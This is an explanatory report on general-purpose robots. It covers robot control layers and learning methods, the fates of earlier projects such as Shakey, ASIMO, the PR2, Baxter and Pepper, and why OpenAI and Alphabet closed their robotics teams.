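# Language-Model Control of Robots and How Soon General-Purpose Robots Will Arrive

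## What is a general-purpose robot, and what would count as its arrival?

A general-purpose robot is one that can do many different physical tasks, including new ones, in places not designed for it. No machine in common use fits that description. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, and robot vacuum cleaners are common in homes, but each does only one job or a few. Researchers have built human-shaped robots since the early 1970s. Interest rose again after 2022, when developers began training language models (large neural networks that learn mainly from text, and now often from images too) to output robot movements. In 2026, language models not built for robots began to operate them directly.

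### Arms, appliances and general-purpose robots

ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a robot in its draft vocabulary as a programmed mechanism, with motors and some autonomy, that travels, handles objects or positions them. The vocabulary sorts robots by intended use (industrial, service or medical) and has no entry for a general-purpose robot. It calls an industrial robot "multipurpose", but this means only that an engineer can reprogram the same arm for another job. Until then, the arm repeats the same task, and *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the typical example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

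A robot can be autonomous without being general-purpose. A robot vacuum or a driverless car senses its surroundings and works out where to go, so it can cope with a chair that has moved or a pedestrian who steps out. But it has a single purpose, and often its body allows no other. The Roomba vacuum is round so that it can turn in place and flat so that it fits under kitchen cabinets. It cannot clean windows, as Gulf Today's *tech gurus say human like robots are next big thing* (2025) points out. Driverless cars are the most advanced machines of this sort. By late 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the operator Waymo ran roughly 2,500 of them and completed around 450,000 trips a week. These cars are highly autonomous, even on open streets full of strangers, but they can do almost nothing besides drive.

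Handling a variety of objects doesn't make a robot general either. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that Rivière and Denain describe, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets, but it only stores and retrieves them, and it works from a fixed position.

### Why many builders choose a human shape

A humanoid is a robot of roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. ISO's stricter definition requires a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human". A robot can be general-purpose without being humanoid, and a humanoid doesn't qualify if it can only dance.

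The main argument for the humanoid shape is that people have built the world to fit it. Stairs, door handles and dishwashers suit a body of a certain height with two hands. The head of Figure, an American humanoid company, has described the choice as either millions of specialised robot types or a single humanoid that does millions of tasks. *GR00T N1* (2025), which introduced a robot model from the chip company Nvidia, likewise treats humanoids as promising hardware for "the human world". Figure also argues that a humanoid might learn directly from video of people doing chores, because its viewpoint and joints resemble a person's.

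In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes both of Figure's arguments and accepts neither. A humanoid can step into a human job unchanged only if its hands are about as good as human hands, and Brooks argues that no human-like robot hand has yet shown dexterity in any general sense. Industry still relies mostly on suction cups and grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks's own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute. The industry association A3 also concedes, in *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*, that humanoids are not the best form for every job.

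The value of a humanoid body depends largely on whether people will adapt the building to the robot. A warehouse owner can rearrange the floor to suit a wheeled base or a fixed arm, and Rivière and Denain find that the humanoid is rarely the best choice in industry. Few people will rebuild their kitchen for a robot, so fitting human spaces matters more in homes, though legs may be optional even there. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) relays Brooks's forecast that humanoids will soon have wheels for feet and that people will still call them humanoids.

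### How a robot moves

A robot's body consists of rigid parts connected by joints. Actuators, usually electric motors, move the joints. Each independent way of moving is a degree of freedom, so an elbow that only bends has one. ISO discourages this use of the term because in mechanics a single rigid body has at most six degrees of freedom, but roboticists still use it. Figure's *Helix*, a control system from February 2025, coordinates 35 degrees of freedom in a humanoid's upper body, including the fingers.

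Some sensors measure the robot's own state, such as the angle of each joint or the tilt of the torso, while others measure its surroundings. Figure's newer robot has cameras in its head and palms, and fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams.

Between the sensors and the motors sit several layers of control, which run at very different speeds.

| Layer | What it settles | Typical speed |
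|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | Which plate to pick up, and where to take it | From once per task to about 10 times a second |
| Choosing the next movement | Where each hand, foot or joint should be a moment from now | About 10 to 200 times a second |
| Driving the motors | How hard each motor should push to get there | About 500 to 2,000 times a second |

Builders divide control among the layers in slightly different ways. In Figure's Helix, from 2025, the top layer is a language model that takes in camera images and updates the robot's goal seven to nine times a second, while a smaller network sets the positions of the wrists, fingers, head and torso 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, added a third network, which keeps the whole body balanced and commands the actuators 1,000 times a second. The faster networks are smaller, because a large network can interpret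 far more of a scene but takes longer to compute each answer. The top network in the 2025 system has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the one below it has 80 million, while the balance network added in 2026 has 10 million.

University systems look similar. Zhaoyuan Gu's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), describes a planner that runs at 10 hertz (ten times a second) above a controller that runs at 50 hertz. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, Gu used a 50-hertz planner and a 2,000-hertz controller. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) pairs a 50-hertz network with a 500-hertz motor interface.

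The bottom layer often follows a simple rule, which works like a spring with a damper:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Torque is turning force, and Kp and Kd are constants that an engineer chooses. The motor pushes harder the further a joint is from its target, and the second term slows the joint so it doesn't overshoot.

With this division of labour, a robot can stay upright even if its top layer is slow. In *HALO* (2026), a system for robots that work alongside people, the middle layer issues a command only twice a second, and the balance layer updates 25 times during each command. But a layer that acts twice a second can miss a short event entirely. A glass knocked off a table, for example, hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

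Layers also make the upper level replaceable. In *TWIST2* (2025), a system for collecting humanoid training data, either a person or a neural network at the upper level can send the lower level the same kind of command. In principle, a language model can send these commands too.

### How a robot learns its movements

A policy is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Some policies are for locomotion, which is moving the robot's own body, and some are for manipulation, which is handling objects. Manipulation usually requires more precision. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

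Engineers now mostly train policies instead of writing them by hand. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce recorded examples of a task. The examples often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the engineer Benjie Holson says that developers usually have someone teleoperate the robot through the task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings. Helix learned from about 500 hours of such data.

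In reinforcement learning, the policy tries movements, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. For one of Gu's walking policies, the formula gave the full position reward when a foot was exactly where a reference motion placed it, and about 37% of that reward when the foot was 5 centimetres away. Other terms penalised jerky movements and excessive torque.

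A physical robot would break long before it made enough mistakes to learn much this way, so developers run the trials in simulation and then move the policy to a physical robot, a process called sim-to-real transfer. No simulation matches reality exactly, so developers usually vary the simulated physics, such as the weight of a load or the friction in a joint, so widely that the physical robot is effectively one more variation. Figure trained its balance network in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

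The methods work best in combination. Gu began with 50 teleoperated demonstrations in simulation, used scripted programs to expand them to 1,000, and trained a planner to imitate them. The planner had a decent success rate, but small errors accumulated over long tasks and caused some of the tasks to fail. Gu then improved the planner with reinforcement learning, which exposed it to the consequences of its own errors. Successful demonstrations don't show those consequences.

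### Moravec's paradox

All this effort goes into things a small child does without thinking. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) described what is now called Moravec's paradox. It is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A pocket calculator instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers, which most people would struggle to do in their heads, but fishing a fork out of a sink of soapy water, which almost anyone can do, is the kind of task that is hard for a robot.

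In his later essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls how laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but their best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they depend on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Abstract reasoning is so recent that humans are not yet very good at it. His essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* adds that computers were also too limited. On a machine that executed a million instructions a second, a single image filled the memory and serious analysis of it took hours. The paradox is that people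 misjudge which tasks are hard, and it does not prove that machines cannot handle objects.

The pattern was still visible in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's index, an AI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, while the best team in a contest of household tasks fully completed 12.4% of them. (The index's summary calls these "real household tasks", but they were simulated.) On shorter and simpler simulated manipulation tasks, the best method had a success rate of 89.4%.

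People can also underestimate robots. In 2025 Holson proposed a set of tasks for humanoids that an eight-year-old could do, such as turning a key in a lock, and expected several of them to require a sense of force. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing them with cameras alone, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at around 52%. A robot that can do a task may still be too unreliable for anyone to depend on, so it helps to divide "arrival" into steps.

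### Four stages of arrival

1. **Demonstration.** Someone has shown the robot doing the task, perhaps in a room prepared for it and perhaps after many attempts.
2. **Unfamiliar places.** The robot does the task in buildings, and with objects, that its training did not include.
3. **Paid work.** A customer pays for the result, and nobody stands by to rescue the robot.
4. **Common use.** The robot is cheap and reliable enough that ordinary households or businesses have one.

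Rivière and Denain use a similar scale with five categories, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". They judge adaptation to new places separately, which makes sense because a warehouse robot can be profitable for years in one building arranged to suit it. A single-purpose machine can therefore skip the second stage, but a general-purpose robot must, by definition, be able to work in places that nobody prepared for it.

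For the job of clearing a table after dinner, robots have more or less passed the first stage. In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot completed 61 separate actions in four minutes without human intervention, once closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full, but Figure gave no success rate for the task.

The second stage was much less well established. According to Rivière and Denain, as of February 2026 Figure had not shown its dishwasher routine in a new kitchen, and its robot handled plates and glasses but not forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned counters in homes outside their training data. Nobody had tested the small variations that come up on a real evening, such as dried food on the plates or a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

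The third stage requires each action to be very reliable. Suppose the job takes 61 actions, each succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure means the job doesn't get finished that evening. The robot would then finish on about 54% of evenings (0.99^61). To finish on nine evenings out of ten, it would need to succeed at each action about 99.8% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, since a robot can often notice a failed grasp and try again. But it also leaves out the damage that some failures cause, such as broken glass on the floor.

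A robot could do all of that and still be rare. A restaurant chain might pay for table-clearing robots with an engineer on call, at a price too high for a family. Rivière and Denain list Figure's current model at $130,000. They estimate that a large consumer market would open at around $20,000 for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

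## What became of the general-purpose robots built before 2020?

Most of the best-known attempts at a general-purpose robot before 2020 got no further than the first stage, demonstration. Rethink Robotics' Baxter and SoftBank's Pepper went on to paid work, but only in narrow jobs, and neither became common. All of these machines had serious technical limits, but the projects usually ended for lack of money. The makers and outside observers often disagree about why the money ran out.

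### Shakey

From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, developed a wheeled robot called Shakey with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The proposal mentioned reconnaissance, but the researchers mainly wanted to combine every branch of AI in one machine (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017). Shakey was a rack of electronics with a television camera and a rangefinder on top. The researchers gave it no arm, to keep the hardware simple, so it moved objects by pushing them.

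The team also simplified the robot's surroundings. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the project's technical reports, describes a few rooms with light-coloured walls and large blocks painted plain red, grey or white. The researchers chose floor tiles with no visible markings and used even overhead lighting to remove nearly all shadows.

A large computer controlled Shakey by radio. It stored the world as a list of logical statements, 170 of them at the start of one planned experiment, such as which room each box was in and which doors joined which rooms. The planning program, STRIPS, also had a description of each action: what must be true beforehand, what stops being true afterwards, and what becomes true. It then worked backwards from the goal. Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and has to bring in a box from room 2:

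1. The goal is "a box is in room 1". This is false, so STRIPS searches for an action that would make it true, and finds "push the box through the door from room 2 to room 1".
2. That action requires both the box and Shakey to be in room 2. Shakey isn't there, so "Shakey is in room 2" becomes a new goal.
3. "Go through the door from room 1 to room 2" would achieve the new goal, and Shakey can do it immediately.
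4. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the box back.

Shakey could also recover from some surprises. If a box blocked a doorway, another program could add it to the list and adapt the plan to a different route.

This method works only if the statements are true, and the robot has to check them by looking. One of Shakey's vision routines checked for a clear path by searching the floor for changes in brightness. At steep camera angles, the texture of the supposedly plain tiles set off false alarms, and shadows and reflections could do the same. People also had to write out the conditions and effects of every action by hand. That is manageable for pushing a block, but loading a dishwasher would require statements about wet plates, nested bowls and how hard to grip a glass, and the robot would have to be able to check them all with its camera.

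*Life* magazine introduced Shakey as "the first electronic person" (Darrach, 1970). According to Moravec's *Robot* (1998), it needed hours to plan and carry out a block-pushing task, even on a very good day. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the 2017 history, doubts that it travelled a kilometre in its working life.

The Shakey project ended because DARPA moved its money to speech understanding and to programs that stored expert knowledge. The builders say they still had plenty of ideas, but concede that Shakey fell short of its original aims. Much of the software outlasted the robot. For Shakey, the team invented A*, a method for finding the shortest path, and most route-finding in digital maps now uses some variant of it. Planning programs still describe actions in the project's STRIPS format.

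### ASIMO

Honda began research on two-legged walking in 1986, aiming to build a robot that would help people in daily life. It introduced ASIMO in 2000. According to Robotics & Automation News (2018), the 2011 version was 130 centimetres tall, weighed 48 kilograms and moved at up to 9 kilometres an hour. ASIMO could climb stairs, run and hop on one foot. It could also open a bottle and pour a drink into a paper cup, tightening its grip as the cup got heavier.

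ASIMO was rented out mostly as an attraction. Digital Journal's *'Asimo' Robot Becomes More Human-Like* reported that IBM Japan rented one as a receptionist in 2001 for 20 million yen a year (about $166,000), and that event organisers paid 2 million yen a day. A senior Honda engineer hoped to sell ASIMO once it could "fetch things you ask for".

Twelve years later, ASIMO still had trouble with much simpler interactions. In a 2013 trial as a guide at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, it couldn't tell visitors raising a hand to ask a question from visitors holding up a phone to take a picture. It froze and repeated a programmed line. Naharnet's *Honda's Robot Museum Guide not Yet a People Person* adds that ASIMO relied on six ceiling sensors to locate the crowd, and that visitors had to choose their questions on a touch panel. Honda also couldn't send ASIMO into the Fukushima nuclear plant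 after the 2011 disaster. Honda's president said the robot couldn't cope with rubble and that radiation would disable its electronics, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Honda shows smarter robot, helps in nuclear crisis*.

In 2018, news came out that Honda had stopped developing ASIMO. Honda mainly cites safety and autonomy as the reasons. Its *What We Learned From ASIMO* says that its robots had taken 33.26 million steps in total, and that this experience made its engineers ask what would happen if one fell near children. In Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026), an interview first published in 2022, the engineer Takahide Yoshiike says that complete safety was hard to guarantee. He expected robots that move autonomously among people to take another 10 to 20 years, or longer. Honda decided to develop separate robots for specific purposes because it could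 put them to use sooner.

Others gave less flattering reasons. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which Robotics & Automation News cites, said that Honda could see "no payday on the horizon". IEEE Spectrum's *Honda Halts Asimo Development in Favor of More Useful Humanoid Robots* argued that humanoids from Boston Dynamics had overtaken ASIMO, and that nobody had expected it to be useful outside a demonstration. These accounts are fairly consistent, since a robot that might fall on a child and can't understand a crowd has no household market, and it stops being good publicity once a rival's robot is more impressive. ASIMO kept performing at Miraikan until March 2022 and gave more than 15,000 shows there, according to Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* (2022).

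### The PR2 and Willow Garage

Willow Garage, a privately funded robotics laboratory in California, avoided the problem of walking by putting its two-armed robot, the PR2, on a wheeled base. The PR2 weighed about 200 kilograms. The laboratory wanted to give researchers a common machine and software on which they could quickly build useful applications. In 2010 it lent 11 PR2s to research institutions for free and began selling others at $400,000, with a 30% discount for laboratories that contributed to open-source software. By October 2013 there were just 43 in laboratories worldwide, according to a magazine article quoted in History of Information's *Unbounded Robotics Intends to Sell the First Mass-Produced and Widely Sold Robot*.

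The PR2 could open a door, enter a room and plug itself into a socket. In week-long sprints, engineers also got it to play pool and fetch beer from a refrigerator. Steve Cousins, who ran the laboratory, wrote in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014) that the doors couldn't have self-closing springs and there couldn't be any obstacles near the plugs. He added that at $400,000 "there were no customers for pool playing or even beer fetching", so few people wanted to maintain the code or fix its shortcomings.

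Willow Garage also tried replacing the robot's software with a person. In the Heaphy project, which began in 2009, online workers steered a PR2 through a web browser. IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project* describes the robot fetching snacks, opening beer bottles and making microwave popcorn, and trained operators using it to clean around the office. The PR2 could do far more under human control, which suggests that software was a large part of what limited it.

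But even a skilled operator took much longer with the robot than a person would have taken by hand, partly because operators had only a mouse and keyboard and the internet connection added a delay. The business plan assumed about $15 an hour for cleaning, and Tim Field, the engineer behind Heaphy, couldn't see how that would cover the robot, training, installation and support. At that rate, a $400,000 robot would have to work for about 27,000 hours, or nearly 13 years of 40-hour weeks, to earn back its price. Field left after judging that a viable business was five or ten years away.

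Willow Garage depended on its founder, Scott Hassan, for money. Robohub's *So long, and thanks for all the bots!* (2013) attributes the laboratory's break-up to a decision by Hassan, and it stopped developing new systems that year. Four people had already left to build a much cheaper successor to the PR2, the UBR-1, at Unbounded Robotics, but the company closed in 2014 before anyone found out whether a cheap PR2 would sell. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Unbounded Robotics to Shut Down*, its chief executive said the terms of the split from Willow Garage had prevented it from raising investment. A team member's account, Robot and Chisel's *Blast From the Past* (2020), says they built three robots and ran out of money.

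Willow Garage's software did much better than its robots. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a free collection of programs and tools that lets developers reuse each other's work, so that a laboratory with a new idea about grasping doesn't have to write its own camera and navigation software. Willow Garage passed ROS to an independent foundation, which its developers set up in March 2012, as Robohub's *A decade of Open Robotics* (2022) recounts. The foundation grew with the help of a large DARPA grant, which paid for simulation software for a new robot contest.

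### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

That contest, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA wanted robots that could do useful work in a disaster zone such as Fukushima, with minimal guidance from people at a safe distance. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, including driving a vehicle at low speed, turning a valve and climbing a few stairs. The robots carried their own power, and DARPA deliberately degraded their communications with the operators for much of the run.

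Performance had improved quickly. At the trials in December 2013, where the robots had power cables and a constant link to their operators, 3 of 16 teams earned more than half the points. In the two-day finals, 10 of 23 teams did so under harder conditions, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. By the end of the first day, one robot had completed all eight tasks.

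Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* criticized the challenge because DARPA had simplified most of the tasks since first announcing them. For example, teams could load their robot into the vehicle before the clock started, and no rubble lay between the vehicle and the door. Many robots also needed people to physically rescue them. Some failures were human errors, though. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, concluded from their own experience and other teams' reports that the most cost-effective way to improve performance was to reduce operators' mistakes. The challenge is therefore better evidence about robots with human operators than about autonomous ones. It was also planned to end, so its ending doesn't count as a failure the way the others' do.

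### Baxter and Sawyer

Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded in 2008, had the more modest aim of selling robots to small and medium-sized manufacturers that couldn't afford to have an engineer reprogram an arm for every job. A worker could show the two-armed Baxter an object and then teach it a task by moving its arms. Sawyer, a later model, had one arm.

A conventional factory arm is stiff and strong enough to injure anyone in its way, so factories usually put it behind a fence. Baxter's joints were compliant, with springs between the motors and the arm, so the arm gave way when it hit someone and a worker could easily guide it. But springs also bend under a load or when the arm moves quickly. If the shoulder of a one-metre arm is off by half a degree, the hand is off by almost 9 millimetres. That may not matter when the robot drops parts into a box, but it does when a part has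 to slide into a machine with a millimetre to spare.

Teaching by hand made Baxter easier to program but didn't make it general-purpose. Each lesson covered one job in one arrangement. After someone taught it to pack a box, they still had to teach it to load a machine.

Rethink Robotics closed on 3 October 2018, after raising $149.5 million, according to The Robot Report. Its chief executive, Scott Eckert, said that sales had fallen short, cash had run low and a deal to sell the company had collapsed. MIT Technology Review's *The demise of Rethink Robotics* (2018) presents the closure as a sign of how hard it is to make machines smart. *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, blames the robots' design, which put safety and cost first and did not meet the needs of the manufacturers Rethink hoped to serve.

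ASME's explanation is more convincing, because a competitor was succeeding in the same market. Universal Robots, a Danish company, also sold arms that could work next to people. It announced its 25,000th sale the month before Rethink closed, as Hockett notes in *Farewell to Sawyer and Rethink Robotics*, and later hired more than 20 of Rethink's former employees. Manufacturers would evidently pay for an arm that could work next to people if it did the job well enough.

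### Pepper

SoftBank's Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, was cheap by comparison at 198,000 yen (about $1,790) plus rental fees. The Japanese company promoted it as a robot with emotions that would help with labour shortages. Shops and hotels used it to greet people, and although it had wheels, it usually stayed in one place. Executives recalled in Bloomberg's *SoftBank Halts Production of $1,800 Pepper Humanoid Robot* (2021) that when Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum. It couldn't, and in 2018 SoftBank introduced a separate floor-cleaning robot for businesses.

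Pepper's emotions didn't work well either. Engineers found that the robot switched moods too quickly to seem natural. Bloomberg also describes clashes between SoftBank's managers in Tokyo and the French engineers whose company SoftBank had bought in 2012.

SoftBank halted production of its Pepper robot in August 2020 (Fortune, 2021). A spokeswoman called the halt temporary and said that a rental business doesn't need many new units, according to ABS-CBN News' *Japan's SoftBank suspends production of chatty robot Pepper*. Sources told Reuters that SoftBank had made only 27,000 Peppers, that restarting production would be costly and that the company was cutting jobs across its robotics business (Taipei Times, *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs*). The job cuts make it hard to accept SoftBank's account as the whole explanation.

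### Technical and commercial causes

The commercial products' more basic problem was that buyers could not find enough tasks that the robots did well enough to be worth the money. This problem had technical causes, so a lower price would have solved only part of it. Price alone can't explain these outcomes, since Pepper cost less than a hundredth as much as a PR2. A general lack of demand for robots can't explain them either, given Universal Robots' sales.

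Unlike the other robots, Shakey and the PR2 were mainly for research. Work on both produced software that is still in use, but they were vulnerable because each depended on one funder.

| Project | Stage reached | Main technical limits | Commercial or funding cause of its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | Demonstration, in specially prepared rooms | Weak vision, no arm, hand-written rules for every action | DARPA moved its funding to other areas |
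| ASIMO | Demonstration, with rentals as an attraction | Little autonomy, danger to people if it fell | No profit in sight, according to Nikkei; Honda switched to robots for specific purposes |
| PR2 | Demonstration, with sales to laboratories | Slow, and dependent on convenient doors and sockets | No market for chores at $400,000; the owner changed course |
| DARPA challenge robots | Demonstration, with human operators | Frequent need for rescue, operator errors | None: the contest ended as planned |
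| Baxter and Sawyer | Paid work, one taught job at a time | Low precision, a new lesson for each job | Weak sales and a failed sale of the company |
| Pepper | Paid work as a greeter | No useful physical task, unconvincing emotions | Too few customers; SoftBank cut back its robotics business |

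## Why did OpenAI and Google close their robotics teams in 2020 and 2023?

Both teams worked on robots that learn, so that engineers would not have to write rules for every action or teach every job separately. OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, mainly because robotics had too little data and its other research was moving faster. Google's parent company, Alphabet, shut down Everyday Robots in early 2023 during company-wide job cuts. The difficulty of robotics was only part of the reason for the closures, though it is often given as the whole explanation. Both teams were still making progress when they closed, and later researchers built on their work.

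### A robot hand that learned in simulation

OpenAI's best-known robot was just a hand, mounted in a cage full of cameras. The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers, 24 degrees of freedom and tendons that pull on the joints. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the hand's palm to a target orientation, then to a new one, and to keep going for as long as possible without dropping it.

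The policy learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. At each step, it earned a score:

score = reduction in the angle between block and target + 5 for reaching the target − 20 for dropping the block

Nobody showed the policy how to hold anything, yet it discovered several grasps that people use, such as pinching the block between two fingertips.

The simulation was only a rough copy of the real hand. It had no tendons, for example, and its fingertips were rigid. The researchers therefore varied the simulated physics, a technique called domain randomization. The simulated block weighed between 50% and 150% of its measured weight, and friction could be up to 30% higher or lower. The policy wasn't given these settings in advance, but it had a memory, so it could adapt to them. After it had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy,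 whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Randomization increased the simulated experience the policy needed from 3 years to about 100, which thousands of processors working in parallel got through in about 50 hours. On the physical hand, the policy managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without randomization. But its median in simulation was 50, the most the test allowed, and its ten runs on the physical hand varied from 1 turn to 50. The hand also broke so often that Andrychowicz and colleagues list breakages among their main challenges.

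### Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube

In 2018 the researchers had chosen the range for each setting by hand, which took months of adjustment. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, had a program choose the ranges instead. They called this automatic domain randomization, and it works as follows:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with settings that match measurements of the physical robot.
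2. The program picks one setting, such as friction, and fixes it at one end of its current range. It draws all the other settings at random from their own ranges.
3. It runs the policy in that world and records how many goals the policy reaches.
4. After enough of these tests, it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range a little at that end. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.
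5. Between tests, the policy trains in worlds drawn from the current ranges, and the cycle repeats.

The policy therefore always practises in worlds about as varied as it can handle. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8). The researchers measured the breadth of the ranges as the average of log(upper end − lower end) across all settings. The policy did better on the real hand as the ranges grew broader.

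The fairest comparison between hand-chosen and automatic ranges used the block and gave two policies the same training time and computing power. On the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen ranges managed a median of 1 turn, and the one with automatic ranges managed 11.5. A policy trained for much longer with automatic ranges reached 42. The researchers also retested their 2018 policy, and its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

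A Rubik's cube is much harder to handle than a block, because its faces lock unless they are well aligned. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then gave each policy ten trials on one randomly chosen scramble. (They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is equally difficult and easier to set up.)

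| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Success with 15 face rotations | Success with 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

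No scrambled cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns of a face, and almost all need fewer, so the last column shows close to the worst case. The 20% success rate there represents only two successes in ten trials. The full sequence also included 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 moves. A 20% chance of completing all 43 implies a success rate of about 96% per move, so, as with clearing a table, the robot usually failed the full task even though each move was fairly reliable.

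The policy coped surprisingly well with interference it had not been trained on. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, or poked the cube with a plush giraffe.

### OpenAI's reasons for stopping

The closure of OpenAI's robotics team became public only in 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led it, mentioned it on the Weights & Biases podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* He said that OpenAI made progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and Zaremba had come to think there was a faster way to reach it.

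That way was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of general material. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. Zaremba said, figuratively, that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" than the robotics team's approach, which relied on reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself. Robots had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

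OpenAI gave a similar explanation in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, saying that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from people's ratings of a model's answers, led to faster progress. VentureBeat also suggests a commercial motive. Robotics is expensive, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI could sell GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The two explanations could both be true, since GPT-3 was a scientific and commercial success.

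Zaremba said that he still believed in the team's approach to the robot hand, and that OpenAI would probably have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. But he said that at such a company he would change the method, hiring many people to operate robots, recording a million examples and training a model on them. He had come to think that researchers were too excited about reinforcement learning and neglected learning from examples.

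### Everyday Robots

Everyday Robots began at X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects. Its robot had a wheeled base, cameras in its head, and a single arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* (Brøndmo, 2021), written by the project's leader, reported in November 2021 that more than 100 prototypes were doing chores around Google's offices. They sorted waste, wiped café tables with a squeegee, opened meeting-room doors and pushed in chairs. The team then moved out of X to expand its trials.

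The robots were learning much faster than before. In 2016, before the team used simulation, learning a simple grasp took the equivalent of four months of practice by one robot, and the grasp worked 75% of the time. By 2021, according to Brøndmo, a robot could learn to open doors with a 90% success rate after less than a day of real-world practice, because it had done most of its practice in simulation.

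The most detailed results come from waste sorting. Office workers often put things in the wrong bin, and the robots had to move each item to recycling, compost or landfill. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) started with a simple script that grasped an object about 20% of the time. The script supplied the first examples for reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots. Twenty robots then practised at 20 waste stations in a "robot classroom", where people marked each attempt as a success or failure. The researchers repeatedly retrained the policy on the new data and also sent 23 robots to 30 waste stations in three office buildings. In total, the robots collected 9,527 hours of experience.

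In tests on difficult collections of waste, the final policy correctly sorted 84% of the misplaced objects, compared with 67% for a version trained only in simulation. Real-world data also helped with objects the robots had never handled, and the largest improvement came when the researchers increased that data from half to the full set.

Ordinary office waste was harder. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by about 53% while the pandemic kept most people at home, but by only 39% once the offices filled up again. Bins overflowed, and some items, such as keyboard packaging, were too large for the gripper. The robots also did little work. Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 visits to waste stations over 14 months, or about nine a day for the whole fleet of 23. The robots were there partly to gather data, but no customer would have paid for so little work. They had made some progress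 on the second stage of arrival, working in unfamiliar places, but were a long way from the third, doing paid work.

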